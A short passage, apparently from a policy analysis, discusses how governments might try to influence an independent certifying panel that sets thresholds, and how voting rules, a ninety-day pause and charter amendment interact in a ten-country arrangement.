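Governments that wanted to loosen a threshold would try to influence who sat on the panel, because the rules depend heavily on it. Its members would need the same long terms and secure budget as any other certifier. The panel's agreement matters most when all ten governments want to keep working, since they would already have the eight votes required. They could still amend the charter, but ratification in ten countries would probably take much longer than the ninety-day pause they wanted to avoid.
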